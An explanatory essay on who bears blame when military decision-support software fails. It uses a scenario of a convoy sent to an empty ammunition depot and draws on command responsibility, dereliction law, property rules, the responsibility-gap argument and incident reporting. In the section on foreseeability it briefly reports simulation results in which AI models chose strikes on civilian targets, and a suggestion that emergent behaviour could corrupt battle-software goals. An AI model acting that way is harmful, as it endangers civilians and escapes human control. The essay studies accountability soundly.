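When a link fails, each device has to store its own log and send it later. A summary of the time, position, decision and software version takes only a few hundred bytes, so a boat can often send it over a weak radio link, which preserves some record if the boat later sinks with the full log on board. Device clocks can also disagree, especially under GPS jamming, because many devices set their clocks by GPS. If two clocks differ by two minutes, an investigator may be unable to tell whether the captain approved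 the plan before or after a warning arrived. Numbering the entries on each device preserves their order and makes it obvious if someone has deleted one.

### Command responsibility in international law

International law can punish commanders for their subordinates' actions only if those actions are crimes. *Command Responsibility and Failure to Act*, a 2021 fact sheet from the International Committee of the Red Cross, describes two main tests. The commander must have known, or had reason to know, that subordinates were committing a crime or about to commit one. The commander must also have failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish it.

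Command responsibility is not strict liability, because a court cannot presume that a commander knew of subordinates' crimes and can expect only measures within the commander's power. But commanders who fail to keep themselves informed can also be liable, and prosecutors need not show that the failure to act directly caused the crime. Formal rank matters less than whether the person could actually control the subordinates.

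Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, military commanders can be responsible for subordinates' crimes they "should have known" about. According to the ICRC, the test is harder to meet for civilian superiors, who must have known of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them. The United States is not a party to the Rome Statute or to Additional Protocol I, which has a similar rule, but the ICRC considers the basic rule customary law in every kind of armed conflict.

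Decision logs can help prove what a commander knew. If a general receives weekly reports showing that a targeting team keeps approving strikes on buildings its own analysts have marked as schools, the general has reason to suspect a crime, and not having read the reports would be a poor defence.

The doctrine does not cover honest mistakes well. War crimes generally require intent or something close to it, so if every reviewer sincerely believes an outdated entry, as may have happened at Minab, there may be no crime that the commander failed to prevent. The software cannot have committed one either, because the law does not treat software as capable of crime. The empty depot is not a war crime, so this body of law does not apply to the colonel.

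### Dereliction of duty

The captain is more likely to face a charge of dereliction of duty under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law of the American armed forces. Under the 2015 text of the Department of Defense's Manual for Courts-Martial, prosecutors must prove that the accused had a duty, knew or reasonably should have known of it, and failed in it wilfully, negligently or through inefficiency with no reasonable excuse. A law firm's guide, *Article 92 UCMJ Dereliction of Duty*, gives the same test from the manual's 2024 edition.

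Negligence here means taking less care than a reasonably prudent person would in the same circumstances. Under the 2015 text, the maximum penalty for negligent dereliction was three months' confinement and the loss of two-thirds of pay for three months. If the dereliction resulted in death or serious injury, the maximum rose to a bad-conduct discharge, loss of all pay and 18 months' confinement.

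In *United States v. Lawson* (1993), the Court of Military Appeals applied this standard to a night movement of vehicles. In 1988 First Lieutenant Lawson had to post Marines in pairs as road guides during a desert exercise and give his superior a list of their names. He was two Marines short. He left Lance Corporal Rother alone about 400 yards from the checkpoint, ignored warnings from two other Marines about splitting the pairs, and made no list. Nobody collected Rother after the exercise, and he died of exposure.

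Lawson argued that officers making difficult tactical decisions should be criminally liable only for gross negligence. The court disagreed and upheld his dereliction conviction under the ordinary negligence standard. Prosecutors had not charged him with causing the death. In *United States v. Blanks* (2018), the highest American military court rejected another challenge to the negligence standard.

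A unit's standard operating procedure can impose duties, so the colonel may create legal duties when she writes one for the convoy desk. Her two officers cannot do the full six-minute check for every recommendation, so if she requires it, they will break the rule every day. She would do better to require something the captain can do, such as phoning the depot before any convoy leaves to collect ammunition.

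The manual also distinguishes ineptitude from dereliction, so a recruit who practises earnestly but cannot pass the rifle test is not derelict. An officer who did his best to check the software's plans might have a similar defence if nobody had taught him how.

### Responsibility for property

If the shells themselves are missing, the Army also has to determine who was responsible for them as property. The U.S. Army's *Property Accountability* (2023) is the main regulation, and a companion regulation, AR 735-5, covers relief from responsibility. Diaz (2026), in *Command Supply Discipline Program (CSDP)*, a set of training slides for employees at Fort Bragg, lists five types of responsibility, which FitzGerald explains in more detail:

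| Type | Where it comes from | Who might have it for the shells |
|---|---|---|
| Command | Command of the unit; the commander cannot delegate it | The colonel |
| Supervisory | A supervisory post, with or without a signature | The officer in charge of the depot |
| Direct | Signing for the property | The sergeant who signed for the stock |
| Custodial | Looking after property in storage | The storekeeper |
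| Personal | Physical possession | A driver carrying the shells |

"Command responsibility" in this table concerns the care of property, not war crimes. Several people can be responsible for the same shell, but none of them has to pay for it unless the investigator also finds a loss, negligence, and a direct link between the two. A 2015 legal note from the U.S. Army calls this link "proximate cause", meaning that the negligence led to the loss in a continuous sequence "unbroken by a new cause".

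The standard of care can be demanding. FitzGerald warns that officers who take an inventory must physically see the items, because relying on someone else's word is no defence to negligence. Relying on a figure from the software would presumably be no defence either. *Record of Proceedings AR20230013082*, from the Army Board for Correction of Military Records (ABCMR), describes a company commander who tried to keep track of the unit's property but did not update the receipts every month. The investigation recommended charging the commander $7,120.50.

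DoD's *Financial Liability for Government Property Lost, Damaged, Destroyed, or Stolen* (2025) sets the rules for when a stock record does not match what is on the shelves. Staff first research the cause. If they cannot explain a difference in ammunition, they must open an investigation whatever its value, even if the depot has more shells than the record shows. The investigator should not work directly under the officer accountable for the stock, and must establish whether anyone broke the procedures or was told to ignore them.

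At the eastern depot, however, the research may show that the depot issued its last shells to another battalion the previous morning and a clerk forgot to record it. Staff would then correct the record and treat the discrepancy as resolved, since the Army has not lost any shells. Under the property rules, they would have no reason to look further, even though the missing entry left the guns without ammunition. The colonel would therefore need her own inquiry into the decision to send the convoy.

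### The responsibility-gap argument

Some philosophers argue that such an inquiry will sometimes find nobody to blame. In 2004 Andreas Matthias used the term "responsibility gap" for harm caused by machines that learn. Robert Sparrow made a related argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to blame people for an outcome only if they could have foreseen it and had enough control to prevent it.
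2. A system that learns may behave in ways that its makers could not foresee and its users could not control.
3. Nobody can meaningfully blame or punish the system itself.
4. For some of the harm it does, therefore, nobody can fairly take the blame.

Sparrow concluded that no one could fairly hold the programmer, the commander or the machine responsible for deaths caused by an autonomous weapon. Since he thought a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths it causes, he argued that using such weapons would be unethical.

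Foresight and control are reasonable conditions for punishment, and the military offences described above largely respect them. Accountability is different because commanders accept it with the job, regardless of fault. Sparrow would object that it is unfair to hold a commander responsible for something she could not control. That is a good reason not to imprison her, but a less convincing reason not to make her explain and correct the failure. Knowing she would have to do so also gives her a reason to examine the software before she relies on it.

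Whether anyone could have foreseen the failure depends on how precisely they had to foresee it. The DoD rules on property give the example of someone who parks a dump truck on a slope without setting the brake. The driver does not know when the truck will roll or what it will hit, but a prudent person would have set the brake. Similarly, nobody could have predicted that the software would select the eastern depot that night, but anyone who has worked in supply knows that stock records are sometimes wrong.

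Testing also makes more failures foreseeable. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises with three commercial AI models making countries' decisions. LLaMA-3.1 chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini-2.5. Newer models have since replaced both, and the simulations do not predict how a military version would behave. But an official who saw such results and still chose the model with more strikes on civilian targets would struggle to argue that such a strike was unforeseeable.

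The argument is strongest when careful people have tested a system thoroughly and it still fails in a new way. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, describe emergent behaviour, in which parts of a complex system interact in ways that nobody programmed or can readily explain. They suggest that this could corrupt the goals of battle-management software and make its targeting inaccurate. If everyone took reasonable care, it would be wrong to punish anyone for such a failure, just as it would be if a bridge collapsed because of a flaw unknown to engineers. Someone still has to find the cause and prevent similar failures, which can no longer be called unforeseeable.

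Few people dispute that punishing software is pointless. The practical risk is that people will feel less responsible when they use it, which Zampaglione and colleagues discuss as a "moral buffer". Contributions from many people can also obscure who is responsible, a gap Drinkall describes as agency spread across people and AI.

In his essay for the Modern War Institute, Santoro proposes holding everyone in the chain answerable for their own part. This addresses much of the argument, as long as engineers and buyers left records of their decisions as clear as the captain's.

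### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame, even if the operator had little control over what happened. She calls this a "moral crumple zone" because blaming the operator protects the technology, as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Her examples include Air France Flight 447 and the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a misleading indicator light led operators to think a valve had closed when it was stuck open.

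Similarly, the log at the convoy desk records the time of the captain's approval to the second, but not the meeting two years earlier at which officials decided to put the date of the stock record in a menu. An investigator with only the log would probably blame the captain for carelessness. Logging his work in more detail would make this problem worse unless the Army also recorded who approved the screen design, who accepted the test results and who decided how many officers the desk needed.

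Elish's case studies do not show how often operators take blame that belongs elsewhere, and an operator can be both nearest to a failure and at fault. Lawson had too few Marines, and his battalion commander had given no detailed instructions for collecting the guides. But Lawson knew he had left a man alone in the desert, and he could have written down the location.

### Who is at fault for the empty depot

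The captain's workload excuses what looks like a careless 40-second review. He received 90 recommendations that hour, which left an average of 40 seconds for each. With only three, he would not have had that excuse. Spending longer on the screen might not have helped anyway, because the date was in a menu and the plan otherwise looked sound.

A phone call to the depot would have helped, since the storekeeper could see the empty shelves. If the colonel's procedure required a call and the captain did not make one, he was probably derelict. The 40 seconds on the screen are not enough to decide this, because he might have phoned at 12.50, before he opened the recommendation, and received a wrong answer. The phone records would therefore affect the verdict more than the screen time. If they show that the line was dead, the investigator should ask whether the captain could have reached the depot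 by radio or chosen the northern depot instead.

He could be derelict for skipping a required call even if nobody at the depot would have answered. But if soldiers died because the guns had no shells, a court should not convict him of causing their deaths unless the call could have changed the outcome.

The colonel is accountable in every version, but how much she is at fault depends on what she knew. If the major had written to her a month earlier that the night desk was receiving 90 recommendations an hour, and she did nothing, her failure was more serious than the captain's. If she had asked for more officers and division headquarters had refused, headquarters is partly at fault, although she could still have reduced the number of plans that needed approval.

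The officer accountable for the depot's records owns the data. One missed entry is an ordinary mistake by a clerk, but three months of late entries that the officer knew about and did not correct would be negligence. An entry may also arrive late because the network took 20 hours to deliver it, even though the clerk recorded the issue on time. To distinguish these cases, the log needs to show both when the clerk made the entry and when the software received it.

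The programme office, which manages the software for the Army, chose to put the date in a menu. If a test report had shown that officers in trials missed most of the old stock reports, as the major did in the brigade's own test, and the office had still released the screen unchanged, the office would deserve a large share of the blame. The brigade would be at fault if the office had put the date on the main screen and the brigade's staff had moved it to make room for a map.

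The supplier's position depends mainly on its contract and on what it told the government. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court protected makers of military equipment from liability for design defects if the government had approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the maker had warned of dangers that it knew about and the government did not. A written warning that the model treats a 31-hour-old stock figure like a new one would help the supplier and count against the programme office. An internal email that described the problem but never reached the government would have the opposite effect.

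If the log is accurate and no procedure required a phone call, the captain did about as much as the arrangement allowed. The clerk made the original mistake, but clerks will always miss some entries. Most of the fault then lies with the people who gave one officer 90 decisions an hour and a screen that hid the date.

### Incident reports and blame

The colonel would prefer to learn about the hidden date before it leaves anyone without ammunition. That depends on people reporting near misses, such as a convoy that turned back because a driver happened to know the depot was empty. A useful report can be short, listing what the software recommended, what was wrong, how someone noticed, what happened next, and the software's version number.

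Civil aviation already has a way to collect such reports. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American pilots, air traffic controllers and others, and it removes their names before sharing the lessons. NASA has no power to punish them. The Federal Aviation Administration, which does, generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days, but not for crimes or accidents. After aircraft accidents, the U.S. Air Force conducts a safety investigation, in which investigators can promise witnesses confidentiality, and a separate investigation for legal purposes. The Senate's proposed repository for AI incidents would need similar protection for people who report, or people might submit few reports.

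Without that protection, blame can discourage overrides. Suppose the captain suspects that a plan is wrong. If he overrides a good plan, everyone will know who delayed the convoy. If he approves a bad one, he can blame the software, and he expects to get into trouble only one time in five. If *p* is the chance that the plan is wrong, overriding is safer for his career only when:

1 − *p* < *p* / 5

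This is true only when *p* is above 83 per cent, so he would approve a plan that he thought was 80 per cent likely to be wrong. But if approving a bad plan does nine times as much harm as rejecting a good one, the brigade would want him to override whenever *p* is above 10 per cent. Punishing bad approvals more severely would lower his threshold, but could also lead him to reject too many sound plans and hide his mistakes.

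Fear of punishment can also make a desk look safer than it is. Suppose a desk has 50 near misses a month and its officers report 20 of them. The colonel punishes one of the officers who reported, and the next month she receives five reports, though the number of near misses may not have changed. She could check this with the errors that the testing team inserts. If officers still catch 45 of 60 but report only 10 of those 45, they have become less willing to report.

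Protection should not extend to the sergeant who falsified stock records to hide his thefts, or to officers who wilfully ignore a duty. Protection should also depend on prompt reporting. According to the Court of Military Appeals, Lawson did not reveal where he had left Rother until Rother's company commander confronted him, more than 40 hours after Lawson posted the guides. The opinion does not explain the delay. A report the next morning would have given searchers more than an extra day to find Rother.
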